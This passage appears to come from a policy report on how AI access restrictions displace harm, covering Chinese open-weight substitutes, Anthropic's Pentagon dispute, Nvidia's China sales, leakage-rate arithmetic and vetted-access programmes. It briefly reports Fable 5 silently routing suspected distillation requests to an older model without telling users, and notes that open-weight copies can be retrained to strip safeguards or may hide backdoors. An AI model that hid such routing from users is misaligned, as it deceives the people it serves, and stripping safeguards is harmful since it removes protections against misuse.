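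The published figures show no obvious jump in Chinese models' share by the autumn, although a much higher share would be expected if the suspension had driven many customers to them for good. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens in the week ending 13 September, or 48%. In the week ending 22 November, they processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion, or 53%. Their share probably did rise over those months, but these counts may not be fully comparable with the April one, because the November total appears to include only the nine most-used models.

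OpenRouter's weekly totals could easily hide a smaller movement of customers. They exclude customers who buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, as large businesses often do. A European bank that bought Claude from Anthropic and dropped it in June would not appear in the figures. The totals also cannot distinguish a customer who tried GLM-5.2 for two weeks from one who switched to it permanently. Telling them apart would require account-level records of which models Fable 5's first users were running in July and August.

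The suspension may matter more for decisions that customers had not yet made. A company choosing a model in 2027 now knows that Washington can switch one off overnight. ORF Middle East had argued before the order that countries without frontier developers should make sure they could always change supplier. Some may therefore keep a Chinese model in reserve while still using an American one, and token counts would not show a model that is never used.

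### Most of the shift looks like a response to price

Many of the Chinese models on OpenRouter are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it independently of the developer. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year. The change in share gives the impression that customers abandoned closed models, which they can reach only through the developer or its partners. The quantities suggest otherwise:

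| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Open-weight share | Open-weight tokens (trillions) | Closed-model tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | 5.4 | 31% | about 1.7 | about 3.7 |
| 23 November 2026 | 250 | 78% | about 195 | about 55 |

*(The last two columns are calculated from OpenRouter's figures.)*

Use of closed models grew about fifteenfold while open-weight use grew more than a hundredfold. This shift did not require any customer to give up a closed model, though some may well have done so. It came mostly from new work, much of it by AI agents, which are programs that call a model many times to finish one task. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. In October the average request from an agent was about 24 times as long as one from a person, so small differences in price add up quickly.

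Those price differences are large. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, they cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East. On OpenRouter, closed models processed about a quarter of the tokens in November but accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies that customers paid very roughly eight to ten times as much per token for them as for open ones.

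Demand inside the United States is probably the best evidence that price matters more than restrictions. American companies faced neither Anthropic's ownership rule nor any ban on foreigners, apart from the weeks when Anthropic had to switch its new models off for everyone. Yet *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported that Chinese models were gaining popularity there too because they were affordable and efficient. Customers in Jakarta or São Paulo have the same financial reason to switch, so their use of Chinese models is weak evidence that restrictions drove them away.

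Companies that Anthropic barred, such as Alibaba's foreign divisions, could not have kept Claude at any price. If they bought GLM-4.5 instead, Anthropic's rule was at least part of the reason. But the rule can't explain much of the worldwide shift to Chinese models, because it applied to a fairly small group of companies, cost Anthropic sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and took effect months before the steepest growth in those models' use.

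The spending figures also suggest which customers a frontier restriction would hurt most. Customers who pay ten times as much per token presumably do so for work that a cheaper model cannot do as well, and Yicai Global notes that foreign models remain highly competitive for these high-value tasks. A call centre that loses Claude can probably manage with DeepSeek, but a team that was using Mythos 5 to search an operating system for flaws may have no real substitute.

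### A supplier that cannot cut anyone off

Every substitute considered so far came from a supplier that could still restrict the customer's use of it. Paragon, for example, can withhold the updates its spyware needs. OpenAI could suspend the users it linked to Alibaba, since their requests passed through its servers.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over a downloaded copy. It never receives the user's requests, so it cannot see what they are for. The copy needs no updates to keep working, and neither the developer nor its government can recall it. A user can also retrain the copy to weaken its safeguards. DeepSeek released its V4 models under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on use.

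Most people do not run these models themselves, because a model with 750 billion parameters takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. They instead rent access from hosting companies, which can keep logs and close accounts if they choose to. But a customer that one host turns away can try another. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) counts at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. A government or a large company can also buy the hardware and do without hosts.

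Several of these hosts are American, and many run on American chips, so the US government could probably make Chinese models harder to rent abroad by pressuring the hosts. That would also take cheap models away from many legitimate users.

Some customers see the lack of control as an advantage, because an order like the one of 12 June cannot reach a model on their own servers. ORF Middle East cautions that they are exchanging one kind of dependence for another. Developers of open-weight models generally keep their training data and methods secret, so holding a copy of a model does not allow a buyer to rule out backdoors or security holes.

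For someone trying to prevent misuse, an open-weight model is the worst sort of replacement in that nobody supervises its use, but it usually arrives later than the frontier model. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose a new frontier model would help attackers for two years before defenders caught up, doing the same harm each month. If a restriction keeps attackers away from it completely and they get an equally capable open-weight model eight months later, they still have 16 of the 24 months, a leakage rate of about 0.67. The restriction then does more harm than good only if the open-weight model does over 50% more harm per month than the frontier model would have, which is possible because its use is unsupervised.

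### Chinese developers may be falling further behind

The length of that delay has become harder to predict. The substitutes were improving quickly in July 2026, when The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026) reported that Z.AI and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had just released models that rivalled those of American companies. By late November, however, the newspaper was reporting delays.

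Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. It missed the date partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new US licensing rule for chips rented in foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November, could delay the release into 2027. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more.

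A slower release schedule makes the substitute weaker even if each new model is as good as before. If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three, leaving customers about three months further behind the frontier. In the example above, a delay of 11 months instead of eight would lower the leakage rate from 0.67 to about 0.54, so an unsupervised model would have to be about 85% more harmful per month before the restriction backfired.

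Limits on who may use American models therefore work better when limits on chips hold back the Chinese alternatives. Anthropic's ownership rule may also help hold those alternatives back, apart from its effect on ordinary customers, because it shuts out companies such as Alibaba that could otherwise train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's and Google's sales in Singapore weaken this benefit if either company fails to notice distillation.

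These reports are mostly forecasts, and the chip rule had been in force for only a week when the Business Times article appeared. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the outlook as dire. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. That is only slightly longer than the eight months the US government estimated for DeepSeek in April, though the two estimates may not measure the same thing. Chinese developers are also trying to manage with less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times that size.

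Even if the forecasts are right, the new limits affect only models that Chinese developers have not finished. The chip rule does not stop hosts outside China from serving existing models, and customers who have downloaded a copy can keep using it indefinitely.

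## Where AI developers and chipmakers turn after losing customers

There is little evidence that any frontier AI company has turned to riskier buyers because it lost a class of customer. The two best test cases are Anthropic, which lost the US military as a customer in 2026 after refusing to allow certain uses of Claude, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, which lost most of its Chinese business. Both kept growing very quickly. NSO Group, by contrast, was running out of cash when its chief executive proposed selling to risky governments.

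### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed military users to apply Claude to foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not to mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

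In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that he had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

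Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that officials had conceded its technology was no riskier than any other developer's. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

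On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the company's good intentions made no legal difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

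### The June memorandum on usage limits

On 5 June, while both lawsuits were pending, Trump signed a memorandum on national security agencies' use of AI. A separate order a week later cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

Experts describe the memo's effect on contracts differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* calls termination a requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a power to end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration. A developer that keeps insisting on usage limits could plausibly meet that description. If termination is optional, an agency that badly needs the developer's model could keep using it.

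*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) reports that companies may not alter those models without approval. A vendor's ability to cut off a customer is one of the main protections against misuse, so these rules make the military a riskier customer. However, the memorandum also bans the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens.

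### Who took over the military work

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from several companies. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as replacements in Maven, a military data system run by the contractor Palantir. Both had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

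Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals and investors were calling small defence AI startups. Outside the military, the US health department told staff they could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (Washington Technology, 2026).

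Michael said military users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had written the memo justifying the ban, and Palantir depends on Pentagon contracts, so neither man is a neutral judge of the replacements.

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from 6 March to stop using Anthropic's products, but Claude was built into so many systems that the switch took until around the start of October, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The military kept using Claude until the replacements were ready, so it never went without a frontier model, unlike Jordan, which waited years for armed drones.

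The terms Anthropic's replacements accepted matter more than how quickly they stepped in. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so OpenAI, xAI and Google presumably accepted some version of it, though they may have negotiated exceptions or kept technical safeguards in their models. If they did neither, Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using frontier AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to, and the leakage rate of its two limits is close to 1.

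The rate could exceed 1 if Anthropic's punishment leads other developers to weaken their own rules. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court, so the replacement vendors may face some pressure from their own staff to keep limits.

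### What Anthropic did after losing the work

Anthropic could have looked for a foreign military with fewer scruples. The court rulings and the coverage of the dispute contain no sign that it did, but they concern the Pentagon's decision rather than Anthropic's sales, so evidence of a new foreign customer would be unlikely to appear in them.

Anthropic's known conduct mostly suggests that it was not turning to riskier markets. It still wanted to work with the US government, and Lin noted in August that officials were discussing sensitive uses of its Mythos model with the company. In July it began closing loopholes in its ban on Chinese-owned customers, a class it considered dangerous, though a company desperate for revenue would have had reason to leave them open.

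Anthropic loosened its rules for the Pentagon before losing it as a customer, offering during negotiations to drop most of its restrictions. The prospect of losing a large buyer can therefore weaken a vendor's standards even if the vendor never looks for another buyer. A study that checked only whether Anthropic signed riskier customers after March 2026 would miss this effect.

The direct loss was small. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have paid Anthropic $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

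Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business because other customers also became wary. The company had an interest in showing the courts a large loss. But US suppliers of blacklisted Chinese firms also reduced business with customers that weren't on any blacklist, so many contractors could plausibly have dropped Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### Nvidia grew faster outside China

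The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia's annual reports give its sales there, including Hong Kong:

| Year to late January | Total revenue ($ billion) | Sales to China ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% |

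China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in three years, but Nvidia's sales there more than doubled, partly because it designed weaker chips that stayed within US export limits. A vendor can sometimes keep a restricted customer by changing the product instead of finding new buyers.

That became harder in April 2025, when Washington required a licence even for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Washington later allowed some sales, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, so US controls did not cause the whole loss. By November 2026, Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

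Redirection can explain at most about a quarter of Nvidia's growth outside China. Sales outside China rose by about $94 billion between the years ending in January 2022 and January 2025. If China had kept its 26% share of Nvidia's sales, it would have bought about $41 billion of products in the final year instead of $17 billion, so Nvidia could have redirected at most about $24 billion to other customers. The rest of the growth came from the worldwide boom in AI.

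Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products. Another $47.5 billion came from a mixed group that includes smaller cloud providers and other businesses, whose purchases had almost tripled in a year. This group probably includes state-backed data-centre companies, but also American firms such as CoreWeave, so its growth is not evidence that Nvidia's customers became riskier.

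### Sales to the Gulf and diversion to China

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the most obvious candidates if vendors replace lost customers with riskier ones. Both are wealthy autocracies planning very large data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42, an Emirati one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

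Even at $100,000 apiece, a high estimate, all 70,000 chips would cost $7 billion, or 6% of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. These two approvals would not have come close to replacing what China might otherwise have bought. Total sales to the region could be much larger, since Commerce may have approved more since then and American cloud companies also install Nvidia's chips there.

The US government also had to approve the Gulf sales, whereas spyware vendors that sold through North Macedonia or the British Virgin Islands were avoiding a regulator. Its approval does not make the Gulf customers safe, because a chip keeps working for whoever has it and Nvidia cannot easily take it back. But because the government approved the sales, any added risk is partly the result of American policy. Nvidia would also have wanted these sales even if sales to China had not been restricted, since Gulf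 governments had their own reasons to buy.

Chips that reach China through other countries are a different problem, because the barred customer still gets the restricted vendor's own product. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. In November 2026, the US restricted seven Southeast Asian companies on suspicion of the same kind of diversion.

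Nvidia earns the same money from a chip sold to a Malaysian company whether the chip stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen, which weakens the vendor's financial reason to prevent diversion. It is also hard to tell from regional sales figures where the chips go. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its sales there. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore.

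### Gulf money for AI developers

A company that needs cash can also raise it from investors it would once have avoided. In a July 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital. That September, the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

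The cost of building frontier models and competition from richer rivals explain Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment better than the loss of customers, which came later. Amodei wrote the memo in the same month that Anthropic signed its agreement with the Pentagon, about seven months before the two fell out, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies only in September. OpenAI and xAI had already taken money from Gulf state funds in 2024.

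Investing in Anthropic would also differ from buying its products. Amodei wanted purely financial investments, which would give Gulf governments a return but no special access to Claude. They could still gain influence if Anthropic came to depend on them for later funding rounds, since a company that hopes for another investment has a reason to avoid offending its investors. But a Gulf fund with a small stake would have much less power over Anthropic than NSO's lenders or the managers of its majority stake had over NSO.

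### Why AI companies have had less reason to accept risky buyers

Their finances look very different from those of a spyware maker in trouble:

| Company and period | Revenue compared with a year earlier | Result | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, first nine months of 2021 | up 4% | Cash at its Pegasus unit fell from $44 million to $16 million | Debt of about $500 million, roughly two years' revenue |
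| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about 12 times as high | Operating loss of $567 million | About $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing |
| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | up 103% | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Supply commitments of $390 billion |

The Anthropic figures come from Fortune, and Nvidia's profit comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia clearly doesn't need a risky contract to pay its staff. Anthropic had an operating loss of only about 3% of its revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Companies usually pay extra for computing power at short notice because they have more customers than they can serve.

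When computing capacity is scarce, serving one customer can leave less for others, much as it can at a spyware vendor short of engineers. But when demand is strong, many ordinary customers are ready to buy the capacity a barred customer would have used.

Suppose a developer has committed to spend $90 million a year on computing, enough to fill $100 million of orders, and has no other costs. Ordinary customers want to place $130 million of orders. A restriction then bars customers who account for $20 million of that. The remaining $110 million still exceeds the developer's capacity, so it still earns $100 million, with a profit of $10 million. A risky buyer who wants $15 million of service at the usual price would add nothing to profit, because the developer would have to turn away other customers to serve it.

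Now suppose ordinary demand was only $105 million to begin with. The same restriction cuts it to $85 million, and the developer loses $5 million a year. Selling to the risky buyer would fill the spare capacity and turn that loss into a $10 million profit. The developer is in much the same position as NSO in 2021.

Even a developer already selling all its capacity would gain if a government paid several times the usual price for a model without safeguards. But the developer would risk far more than NSO did, because it has many more respectable customers who might leave.

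### What could bring the cash motive back

Anthropic's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, making them much larger relative to revenue than NSO's debt was. They differ from debt because the payments presumably stretch over many years and buy computing power that Anthropic can use or perhaps resell. But Anthropic made them assuming that revenue would keep growing fast. Quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, though that is still very fast.

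If demand levelled off, Anthropic would owe money for capacity it could not fill. New investment could cover the gap for a while, but investors would quite likely lose confidence at the same time, because slower growth would worry them. A restriction that removed a large class of safe customers would do the most damage then.

Nvidia faces a milder version of the same risk. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and they now equal nine months of revenue at the $130 billion it forecasts for next quarter. If the large cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for many chips, and state-backed projects might be among the few able to take them. Export licensing would then be the main limit on where those chips went. Nvidia's large profits would let it sell more slowly or at lower prices, which NSO could not afford to do.

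A developer short of money would probably cut research or sell spare computing power before it looked for dangerous customers. It might also seek more money from Gulf funds, on terms less favourable than those Amodei wanted in 2025. NSO, by contrast, ran out of comparable options within months.

If those measures were not enough, the developer could win back an old customer by accepting terms it had previously refused, instead of finding a new one. For Anthropic, that would mean permitting "all lawful uses" to regain the Pentagon and the contractors who left with it. Its customers would then be much the same as in 2025, and the added risk would come from what it allowed them to do.

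## Designing AI access restrictions that allow for displacement

The order that shut down Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 covered foreign nationals everywhere, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds. Officials therefore fall back on emergency export controls and closed-door pressure.

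A better procedure need not be slow, because much of it is asking vendors and buyers questions they can already answer. Governments could use it for laws and developers for their own sales rules.

### Before the restriction

The regulator should begin by listing the vendor's next-best buyers, including those it has recently turned away. A vendor short of revenue may reconsider buyers it rejected, as NSO's chief executive proposed doing in 2021. If a buyer on the list is clearly worse than the one the regulator wants to bar, the rule can cover both. The list should also include existing customers who want looser terms, as the Pentagon did from Anthropic.

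Next, the regulator needs to know how quickly barred buyers could switch to each of their next-best suppliers, whether that supplier keeps logs and whether it can cut off a customer. The regulator should also test each substitute model on the dangerous task itself, because a model that ranks lower overall may be just as good at that task. Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws that prompted the June order. If that was right, testing those models beforehand would have shown that the order could prevent little.

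The regulator also has to check whether the vendor can survive without the lost revenue, by comparing it with the wages and debts the vendor must pay over the next year. Losing a customer like the Pentagon would have little direct effect on the largest AI developers' finances, but a start-up that sells AI hacking tools to a dozen clients might close within six months of a restriction. The regulator could phase in the restriction for such a company, or replace some of the revenue with government orders for defensive work. It could also decide that closure is acceptable and plan for it.

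Asking these questions warns the vendor, which may hurry to sign contracts before the rule takes effect. A short freeze on new sales to the affected class, set to expire automatically, would prevent that.

### Banning buyers or limiting uses

A rule can ban buyers based on their identity, or ban a use for every customer. An identity ban is easy to state, and it may be the only option where nobody can observe how the buyer uses the product. But it fails if the banned company buys through someone else. Just Security, a US publication on law and national security, points out that such a user does not need a copy of the model, because ordinary access through a website may be enough to extract, for example, code for a missile guidance system.

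A limit on use still works against that customer, because it applies to every request. It also lets the customer's harmless business continue, so the vendor loses less revenue and has less need to replace it.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes a limit of this kind that Anthropic built into Fable 5. When a request touched on hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model answered it and the user saw a notice. Requests that looked like distillation also went to the older model, but at first without a notice. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days after the release.

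Limits on use are hard to enforce when the vendor cannot see the use, as with Claude in the US military. They are also imprecise when harmful and legitimate requests look alike. For example, a request to find flaws in software could come from the company that wrote it or from a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its generally available models therefore block most security work, which gives honest defenders a reason to look for another supplier. For hacking ability, the best design probably limits use for everyone except buyers whose identity and purpose the vendor has checked.

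### Subsidiaries, resellers and a way back

Anyone who bans a company has to decide which of its affiliates the ban covers. Anthropic's ownership rule uses a 50% threshold, so it still allows a joint venture that is 49% Chinese-owned. A lower threshold would exclude more of these ventures, but also more harmless firms.

An access restriction needs a separate clause for resellers. The clause should require them to identify the final customer and keep logs, and should revoke their access if they don't. Without it, the restriction pushes barred buyers toward the sellers that vet customers least.

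Access restrictions also need enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports that Rhodium cites, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control bureau, and delayed listing Megaspeed for months. The department listed the company in November 2026, after the reports came out. A deadline for deciding these cases would make such delays harder to hide.

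The rule should also state how a vendor or buyer can regain access, who decides, and by when. Sandvine gave up its customers in non-democratic countries partly to get off the Entity List. A barred AI customer might regain access by changing its ownership, or by accepting logging and an outside audit.

Current US practice falls well short of this. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework under which the government can review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licence. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finalised it in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in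 *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

The law professor Rozenshtein describes the June order to Anthropic as a "standardless export letter". A company can't work to meet conditions it isn't allowed to read. Rozenshtein also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the same month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

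### When a vendor closes or its engineers leave

A vendor that closes leaves behind its code and people who know how to rebuild it. An AI developer also leaves the model's parameters, which a liquidator would normally try to sell to the highest bidder. The restriction should therefore require approval for any sale of the parameters and name a body to take custody of them if no acceptable buyer appears.

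Staff are harder to plan for. A democratic government can't easily stop engineers from emigrating, but it can offer them defensive work at a competitive salary. Foreign companies reportedly pay the best Israeli spyware specialists up to $1 million a year, so matching that top salary for 20 people over two years would cost $40 million. Some of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway, but the program could still be cheap if it keeps a few very skilled engineers from improving a foreign vendor's product for all its customers.

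### Keeping vetted buyers supplied

Staged access means releasing a model to a small group of vetted users and then widening the group. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the idea back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages.

The best-documented recent example is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

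Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It was sensible to begin with the buyers whose exclusion would do the most damage, but this left out small companies and independent researchers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

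In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme for security professionals and created three levels of access. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), sets out the terms. Individuals can apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which lets them attack systems to test them. The higher levels, up to Specialized Access, block fewer requests but require stricter identity checks and security controls.

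Anthropic's access program keeps legitimate buyers from needing a substitute and lets the company keep their business. All participants must agree to let Anthropic retain their data, which should help it notice if someone resells access. However, a security firm whose clients forbid data retention cannot join, so it may turn to an open-weight model that it can run privately.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which RUSI says gives security researchers and companies controlled access to GPT-5.5. RUSI also reports that some researchers have complained that they do not understand what kind of access they have received. It asks who sets the access levels, on what published criteria, and what applicants can do if they are rejected.

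The government can do the vetting instead. In June, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had approved, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. OpenAI said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default". Officials may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out. But they can also favour applicants for political reasons, and an American agency has little incentive to consider the needs of a hospital in Brazil.

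### A ban and a vetting programme compared

Suppose a government wants to keep a model with strong hacking ability away from private penetration testers, firms that break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses. Most of these firms are honest, but a few also attack other people's systems for money. The numbers in this example are invented.

With unrestricted access, the firms would cause 100 units of harm in a year and produce benefits worth 60 units by helping clients fix flaws. Under a complete ban, substitutes let them produce 20% of that harm and 20% of those benefits in the low-leakage case. In the high-leakage case, where a good open-weight model is available, both figures are 80%. The ban also leads the vendor to sell to riskier buyers, who cause 5 extra units of harm in the low-leakage case and 30 in the high-leakage case.

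The alternative is to admit firms that pass a check. The check mistakenly admits firms that cause 10 units of harm and excludes honest firms that produce 10 of the 60 units of benefit. The vendor keeps most of its revenue, so it doesn't turn to riskier buyers.

| Policy | Harm stopped directly | Harm that appears elsewhere | Leakage rate | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, low leakage | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 48 | 27 |
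| Ban, high leakage | 100 | 110 | 1.1 | 12 | −22 |
| Vetting, low leakage | 90 | 18 | 0.2 | 8 | 64 |
| Vetting, high leakage | 90 | 72 | 0.8 | 2 | 16 |

The ban is worth having only if leakage is low. A government that can't tell which case it faces should impose the ban only if it puts the chance of high leakage below about 55%. Vetting does better in both cases, provided the checks cost less than 16 units when leakage is high. Honest firms lose less from a ban when leakage is high, because they can find substitutes too.

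The advantage of vetting depends on how good the checks are. With low leakage, vetting beats a ban only if it keeps out firms responsible for at least 44 of the 100 units of harm. If the model were so dangerous that a single mistaken approval could cause a disaster, the ban would be safer.

How long a restriction lasts also matters. Suppose leakage is low for six months, then high once a rival releases an open-weight model. A ban that lasts the full year gains 2.5 units, while one that ends after six months gains 13.5.

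### What to measure, and when to review

A regulator should decide how to measure displacement and collect baseline figures before it announces the rule. For example, a study of Clearview that started with its settlement would have missed the company's earlier exit from the private market.

| Form of displacement | What to collect before and after | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | The vendor's confidential list of customers, with the offers it refused and any terms it relaxed | Growth that was already under way |
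| Substitution | Which tools barred buyers use for the same task, and how well those tools perform | Buyers who used several suppliers all along |
| Relocation | Where departing specialists go, and new companies that the vendor's owners set up | Moves for pay or politics |

The vendor should have to supply its records under penalty, since it has an interest in what they show. The regulator could also compare buyers just above and just below the rule's threshold. For Anthropic's ownership rule, for example, it would compare companies that are 40–50% Chinese-owned with those that are 50–60%. If both groups moved to Chinese models at the same rate, the rule probably did not cause the move. There may be few such companies, though, and some may sell shares to get under the threshold.

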